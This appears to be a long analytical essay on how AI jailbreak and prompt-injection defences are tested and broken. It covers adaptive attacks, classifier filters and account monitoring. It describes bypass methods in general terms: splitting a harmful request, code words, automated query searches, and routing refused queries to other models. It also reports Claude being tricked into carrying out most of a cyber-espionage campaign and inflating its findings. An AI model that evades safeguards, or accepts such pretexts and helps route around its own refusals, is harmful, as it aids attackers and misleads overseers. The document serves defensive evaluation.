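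These attacks used only well-known methods and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Carlini, in *are adversarial example defenses improving*, wrote that defences were "failing in just the same way as before". Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported the result for every one. No single attack would have broken all 13, so someone had to study each defence separately.

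### What adversarial training achieved

The other two defences in the 2018 study used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples. The better of the two, by Madry and colleagues, looks for the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is a change within the limit, and the loss measures the classifier's error. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change to each picture that increases the loss most. The outer part trains the classifier to label the altered pictures correctly. The attack runs again on the current weights at every step, so the classifier is always trained on new examples aimed at its remaining weaknesses.

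When Athalye and colleagues attacked this classifier, it still correctly labelled 47% of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Four of the broken defences, used on their own and tested on the same collection with the same limit, scored between 0% and 9%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives more recent results for 98 defended classifiers from 2018 to 2024. They come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same set of four attacks. The best classifier labels 75.3% of attacked pictures correctly, and 93.6% of unaltered ones. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. So when nobody is attacking, the defended classifier makes about 13 times as many mistakes, and ordinary users bear that cost. (The two classifiers also differ in design, which may explain part of the gap.)

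Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible because the attack can make a picture ambiguous even to people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that people would label about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. The estimate relies on a handful of participants and assumes that they would correctly label every picture that the best classifier did.

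*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a newer defence that reaches 76.6% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The test differed from the one used for RobustBench's main ranking, so this isn't a new record there. The defence also uses randomness, as did several of those broken in 2018. Its developers averaged over 20 random draws when they attacked it, which is the right precaution, but outsiders have not yet tried to break it.

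Accuracy under attack rose from 47% to 75% in about six years, in tests that used tiny images and set an exact limit on what the attacker could change. Training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

### How developers train refusals

An AI model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on sample requests paired with the answers they want, some of which are refusals. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. When testers discover a jailbreak, developers can add it to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer.

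*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) draws on earlier work to describe two weaknesses of refusal training. Developers train the model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. The model also learned to read a far wider range of text than its refusal training covers, so it may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not refuse it.

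Training on known jailbreaks resembles adversarial training without the inner search for the most damaging input at each training step. That search is harder for text than for images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect but can only replace a word with a different one. Automated searches for jailbreaks are therefore slow, and people still often do better. Developers instead train on a list of jailbreaks that somebody has already found.

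A model trained to refuse a list of known jailbreaks may also refuse prompts that resemble them, so it can learn more from the list than an antivirus scanner can from its signatures. But testing the model on the same jailbreaks, or on close variants, can't show how far its refusals extend beyond the list. The test has to include attacks designed to beat the finished defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

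Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran such a test in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email.

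| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate program that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

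The results for the second type are the most relevant to refusals. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search raised this to 96%. The attackers succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the early history of image classifiers, when training on a fixed set of altered pictures also failed to protect against new ones.

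The researchers used four kinds of attack. One follows gradients, as in attacks on images. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets a score for each attempt and learns to produce better ones. In the third, a model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts so far. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work on each defence, so not every defence faced all four.

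People did best. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the rewriting search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try and the search ran only once. But the best of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios still did better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues tried a standard prompt injection on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence, and it never worked. The rewriting search then succeeded on 75% of the same tasks, typically within about 60 attempts. A useless defence added to this model would therefore have scored perfectly if tested only against the fixed, standard attack.

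### What the twelve failures leave open

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In some tests the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the percentages don't show which defence is best. The study tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injections and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against requests for harmful content, so it is stronger evidence about defences in general than about refusals.

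A defence that attackers can break may still make them work harder. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. In the human contest, 11.1% of attempts succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 250 tries instead of nine. On a wider range of tasks, the rewriting search typically needed 20 tries with MELON and 13 without it when it succeeded. The measured benefit of a defence can therefore be large or small, depending on the attacker and the task.

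Other defences didn't slow people down. Contestants succeeded more often with PromptGuard in place than without it against five of the six models. The difference probably reflects who was playing and how hard they tried, since a detector shouldn't make an attack easier.

Detectors also made the models less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a detector and 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the four. PIGuard may resist attacks partly because it blocks so much, and it might stop fewer of them if its developers set it to a false positive rate customers would accept. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Schneier took a similar view of antivirus software.

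### One contest, three success rates

Earlier in 2025, AISI and Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models, ran a larger public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Over about a month, nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a system with access to medical records.

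The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) worked. The organisers' main success rate, successes divided by user sessions, averaged 12.7%. Every model failed at least once on every target behaviour, so the rate was 100% if one failure counts as breaking a model for that behaviour. The 3.4% figure is closest to the chance *p* in the cost formula, while the 100% figure matters most if a single success could do serious harm.

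Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material. The direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks, so the overall success rate makes refusals look weaker than they were.

Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others. The organisers selected 4,700 working attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the attacks broke most models on 20–60% of behaviours, and with ten tries they broke most models on nearly all. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently harder to break. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, so a developer's next model may inherit some of them.

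### Why jailbreaks are harder to score than images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on attacking and defending models has become harder to do well since it moved from images to language. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, researchers can check whether an attack stays within the limit on pixel changes and whether the model's label is correct. A jailbreak, by contrast, can be any text of any length, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

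Researchers usually ask another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count anything that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. A defence can also score well by accident if its filter works much like the judge, because it blocks the answers the judge would have counted, and harmful answers that both miss don't show up in the results. Rando and colleagues add that people without expertise can't reliably tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

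Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a classifier must label every picture correctly, while a model only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful question into several harmless ones. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

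The FAR.AI price estimates from July 2026 suggest that this judgement is now too pessimistic, at least for some models. The testers broke Grok 4.5 cheaply but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price indicates how much work a break takes, without having to settle whether a model is "robust", which nobody can do. But it covers only the attacks that someone tried, and, as with the 13 image defences, a fully adaptive attacker might break a model for less.

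### Two defences from 2026

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested their own defence against both kinds of attacker. The defence adds safety instructions to every prompt, then has the model reread its answer separately and withhold it if it appears harmful. They first sent 300 harmful requests from a fixed list, once each. They then used a second AI model to attempt the same 300 goals, up to ten times each.

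| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed list | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed list | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every column, but an attacker with ten attempts still defeated it on almost half the requests to Qwen. For Llama, the two simpler defences looked equally good on the fixed list, but with ten attempts the attacker beat spotlighting about twice as often as the reminder, so the list would have misled anyone choosing between them.

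To find out why the extra attempts helped, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the requests to Qwen without letting the attacker read the model's replies. The attacker still beat the layered defence on 41 of them, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying different wordings rather than from reading the replies. If that holds for other models, making refusals less informative won't help much, but limiting the number of attempts will.

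The protection increased wrongful refusals of harmless prompts that were worded to look dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer such prompts. To limit wrongful refusals, an earlier version strengthened only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers dropped that version.

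Both models are small, and an attacker with more than ten attempts would do better. The full set of adaptive tests took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so lack of computing power is a poor reason to test a defence of this kind only against a fixed list.

The other defence, by Zhang and colleagues, is a detector that uses the model's internal representations of a prompt. Each layer of the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, and the detector records which harmless prompts have the most similar numbers at that layer. Harmless prompts stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near openly harmful requests and move closer to harmless ones in later layers.

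Zhang and colleagues first attacked older detectors, many of which check only one layer or a few. One caught almost nothing once the attacker took it into account, and up to 90% of attacks both fooled the model and escaped detection. The new detector caught 85% of adaptive attacks on one model. On another, it caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

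This result is much better than those of the older detectors, but the detector's own designers chose the attack, as did the designers of most of the 13 image defences. The two models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, also date from 2023. Even with an 85% detection rate, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of escaping detection, at least one of ten would get through 80% of the time.

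### Whether researchers gave up

Researchers haven't abandoned adversarial examples. Carlini kept a list of papers on the subject until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. Waseda University, whose *New pages* describes an automatic continuation of the list, had counted another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. Software selects the papers, so the count is approximate, but it comes to more than 200 a month.

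Image researchers more than once abandoned a way of scoring defences. They replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones, then found that their adaptive attacks were too weak. When attention moved to language models, many researchers went back to fixed lists of prompts. Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of these defences was worse in 2025 than it had been for image defences ten years earlier. *do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts, similarly criticises attackers for competing for slightly higher success rates instead of finding new kinds of weakness.

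Better scoring has been slow to spread partly because a good adaptive attack takes an expert's time. AI agents may change that. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini et al. had agents attack published image defences, and the best combination of 2025 models broke 37% of them, compared with 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. If agents get much better at this, authors will be able to use them to attack a new defence before publishing it, though attackers will have the same agents.

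Image researchers also had fewer alternatives than websites, antivirus companies and email providers, which could use other information when their filters weakened. A CIFAR-10 picture comes with no account, sender or history, so a defence can use only the pixels. Most tests of jailbreak defences have the same restriction, and the attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, their search used each alarm to improve the next attempt. On a live service, the same alarm could also have led the company to the attacker's account.

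## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A company that runs its model as a service can put classifiers around it, so that someone who gets past the trained refusals still has to get past a separate program. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are the best evidence that spending on such filters can provide real protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, in which 86% of the prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its own training for protection, and 4.4% worked when the classifiers were added.

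### Written rules and invented examples

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the rules on chemical weapons. The model may explain high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not how to obtain or purify restricted chemicals.

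Anthropic had no user reports like those that spam filters learn from, so it had a model write the training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training produced questions and answers for every category in the rules. The researchers used software to translate and reword this material and to rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and had it invent new attacks. They added harmless questions from contractors to keep false positives down. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for someone to misuse the model.

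Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because users see the text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), this classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

The software around a classifier can fail too. During testing, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on that error.

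### The prototype and the usable version

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, and its lower bound is about 3,200, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

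Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best tester got answers to six of the ten questions, even with all of their jailbreaks combined.

They used this result to roughly model a weapons project as a chain of steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The model is only illustrative, because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could look for the missing answers elsewhere.

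The prototype that the testers attacked was also far too strict for ordinary use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The better-known figures for refusals and compute come from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model as its classifier. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is few enough to be due to chance. This version also increased compute use by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the same improvements to rules covering all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, so wider coverage meant more false positives.

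This later version also produced the fall from 86% to 4.4%. Some of the 10,000 prompts were designed to get around classifiers, but the set was fixed. The HackerOne testers had not attacked this version, so the system with the lowest refusal rate was not the one that faced the strongest human test.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with it. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Then four people did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

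The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker may have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness those people found. The result therefore shows how long the classifiers lasted without monitoring or repairs.

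### Reading both sides of a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words. A classifier that checks only the answer may not flag a passage about "food flavourings", because the user gave the phrase another meaning in the prompt.

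These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. This didn't much reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that lowered the score less.

They replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers then found serious flaws less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers put a much cheaper check in front of it. The final system works in three steps:

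1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. The model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It averages this score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which reads both sides of the conversation.
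3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

The probe sends about 55,000 of every million queries to the classifier, and the system refuses about 500. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses only a little computing and the user never notices it.

The probe takes little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. For one medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

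Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text. This is plausible, but when Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to account for an older detector based on a model's internal representations, they defeated it almost completely.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar human test on each version. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

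| System | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

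The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 classifiers.

The new system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by a system of the first design in the table. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the new rate with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025.

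The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. If the final system were no better than the first design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, but testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

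Paid testers can also miss what specialists find. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the version with two classifiers. Experts outside the programme did, though Cunningham and colleagues say the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Even with these doubts, the classifiers have a better record than distorted text, which stopped people before it stopped programs. Anthropic's filter became much cheaper to run without causing ordinary users more trouble, and it probably became harder for attackers to beat. One reason is that few people have an innocent need for the details of making a nerve agent. People who work in related fields are more likely to have harmless requests flagged. Sharma and colleagues found a larger rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests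 than the separate classifiers did.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI has tested the leading companies' safeguards since 2023, and its results provide outside evidence of how much they have improved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using an attack that was already public. Finding one in the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

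AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A government or a well-funded group could easily get seven hours of an expert's time. Even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' plan, who has $30,000, could pay for it if an expert were willing to help.

The comparison covers one pair of models, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck and on which expert is trying. Davies leads the work at AISI, but in *State of Jailbreaks* he calls this time "a pretty rough metric". The comparison also measures how often the model complied with harmful requests, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

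The improvement didn't extend to everything a model should refuse. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The time needed to break recent models also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore accurately report strong protection against biological weapons while people post real examples of its model producing other harmful material.

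Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment. AISI found little support for some researchers' expectation that smarter models would become harder to fool without special effort. In data from its public contest with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

Grok is a similar example. Timm and colleagues had experts combine known techniques into 500 jailbreaks. Ten worked as universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. These results are consistent with the developer having focused on defenses against biology jailbreaks.

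AISI argues that filters can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. It doesn't expect filters to prevent all misuse. A filter that experts can break in seven hours may still provide this delay, as long as the same ability isn't available from a model with weaker protection.

### The automated attack of February 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against two classifiers used in live services. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against the classifier that reads prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI told both companies before publishing, and withheld the jailbreaks and some details of the method. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal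 jailbreak in its reward programme.

The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a simple human-written jailbreak, and they say such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. So on these services, the classifiers rather than the trained refusals provided most of the protection against a skilled attacker.

AISI's researchers doubt that better classifiers alone will stop the attack, because it is a general method of searching for weaknesses that attackers can rerun after each fix. They advise companies to add batch-level monitoring. They ran their search on accounts exempt from bans, and note that repeated flags would probably have led to an ordinary account being closed.

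Suppose the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and Anthropic closed each account after ten flags. The attacker would use up roughly 33,000 accounts, more than the 20,000 that Anthropic found one reseller running at once. At $0.26 to verify each account by American text message, this would add about $8,600 to a search that otherwise costs $330. The attacker would also have to keep Anthropic from noticing that thousands of new accounts were sending similar material.

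Monitoring works better when the classifier rarely flags innocent people. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 ordinary queries a day would set it off about once every 20 days, so hundreds of flags in one afternoon would stand out. A toxicologist might set it off far more often, which is a reason to have a person review the account before closing it. Companies already catch misuse campaigns by watching accounts, though a careful attacker can spread queries across many accounts and over a long period.

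In defence of the classifiers, AISI points out in its announcement that Anthropic designed them to stop less skilled attackers, who would have smaller budgets and might struggle to carry out such an attack. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The $330 covers only the queries, so it greatly understates what a first success would cost someone starting from nothing.

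This defence is fair as long as skilled attackers keep their jailbreaks to themselves. Crypting services disguise malware for paying criminals who couldn't do it themselves, and a similar business could sell jailbreaks. The seller would do the research once, and each customer would need only the finished text. But selling it widely would make it easier for the developer to obtain a copy and block it.

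Both companies had developed specific countermeasures by the time AISI published. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the attack still evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts across three Claude models, while reducing the models' ability by less than 5%. Developers therefore can't count on a successful jailbreak to make the model's answers much worse.

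### Tests since then

Anthropic extended the two-stage design to cover hacking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes from internal and outside tests that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In one set of hacking exercises with undisguised tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions. However, the first flag came after 27 turns on average, so in many sessions the model had already done some of the work.

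Within days of the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code.

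Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how well the classifier will block new attacks. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

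The FAR.AI tests followed in mid-July. Of the 500 jailbreaks experts assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues say the developers of the weaker models could close much of this gap with methods that other companies already use and have publicly described. They didn't test adaptive methods such as AISI's February attack. Their result therefore supports the claim that classifiers stop attackers who reuse and combine known techniques, and it doesn't contradict AISI's result.

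Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the next version, Fable 5.1, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Outside checks may become rarer. Anthropic released the related Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, which *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes as a first for the company. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI wouldn't get new models from either company. If that continues, the public will depend more on the companies' own accounts of how well their filters work.

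The dispute over Fable 5 shows that people can agree on what a jailbreak did and still disagree about whether it matters. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have scored high in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A company has an obvious interest in scoring jailbreaks of its own model low, but the draft rules allow it only to raise the calculated score, not lower it.

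### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Security staff look for vulnerabilities, write exploits and test their employers' networks by breaking into them. Many of their requests to AI models are dual-use, so a classifier has to let some criminals through or block a lot of legitimate work.

Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of any earlier model, meaning that they deliberately block more requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only material of little use. Customers notice the margin in biology too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the range of biology questions that Fable 5 hands to the weaker model as "sometimes comically" broad. He also notes that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which gives the company time to search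 conversations for signs of misuse that the classifiers missed.

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing a known bug. The hardest to judge are "high-risk dual use" requests, which include writing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it. Anthropic says whether one of these requests is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text. The company therefore expects to block the whole group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

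## Misuse campaigns caught by monitoring accounts

In 2025 a group of hackers got Claude to break into companies and government agencies by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

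Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copy doing it lacked the context to show what the jobs were for as a whole. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time lacks that context too.

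Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write code to exploit it and explore the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims.

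They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. It doesn't describe the signals in detail, but at the campaign's peak the hackers' software sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could type.

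Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Closing the accounts couldn't undo what the hackers had already done by then, which was to take data from some victims and apparently pass their access on to other teams. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Even a short delay matters, because Claude needed only another two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents.

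### One blocked request

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes dozens of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most instructive began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers proposed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines, and the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

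The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, which would have ended the matter if Anthropic had looked only at single interactions. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States to hide its origin, and used a service that keeps no record of what customers send. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

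Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that don't retain data.

The developers had also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They wrote an automatic test that failed if any question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

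Both the block and the bans worked, but they did little to stop the research. Anthropic did learn who was using its models and how they got in, which the company couldn't have learned from the classifier alone. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

### What hackers tell the model

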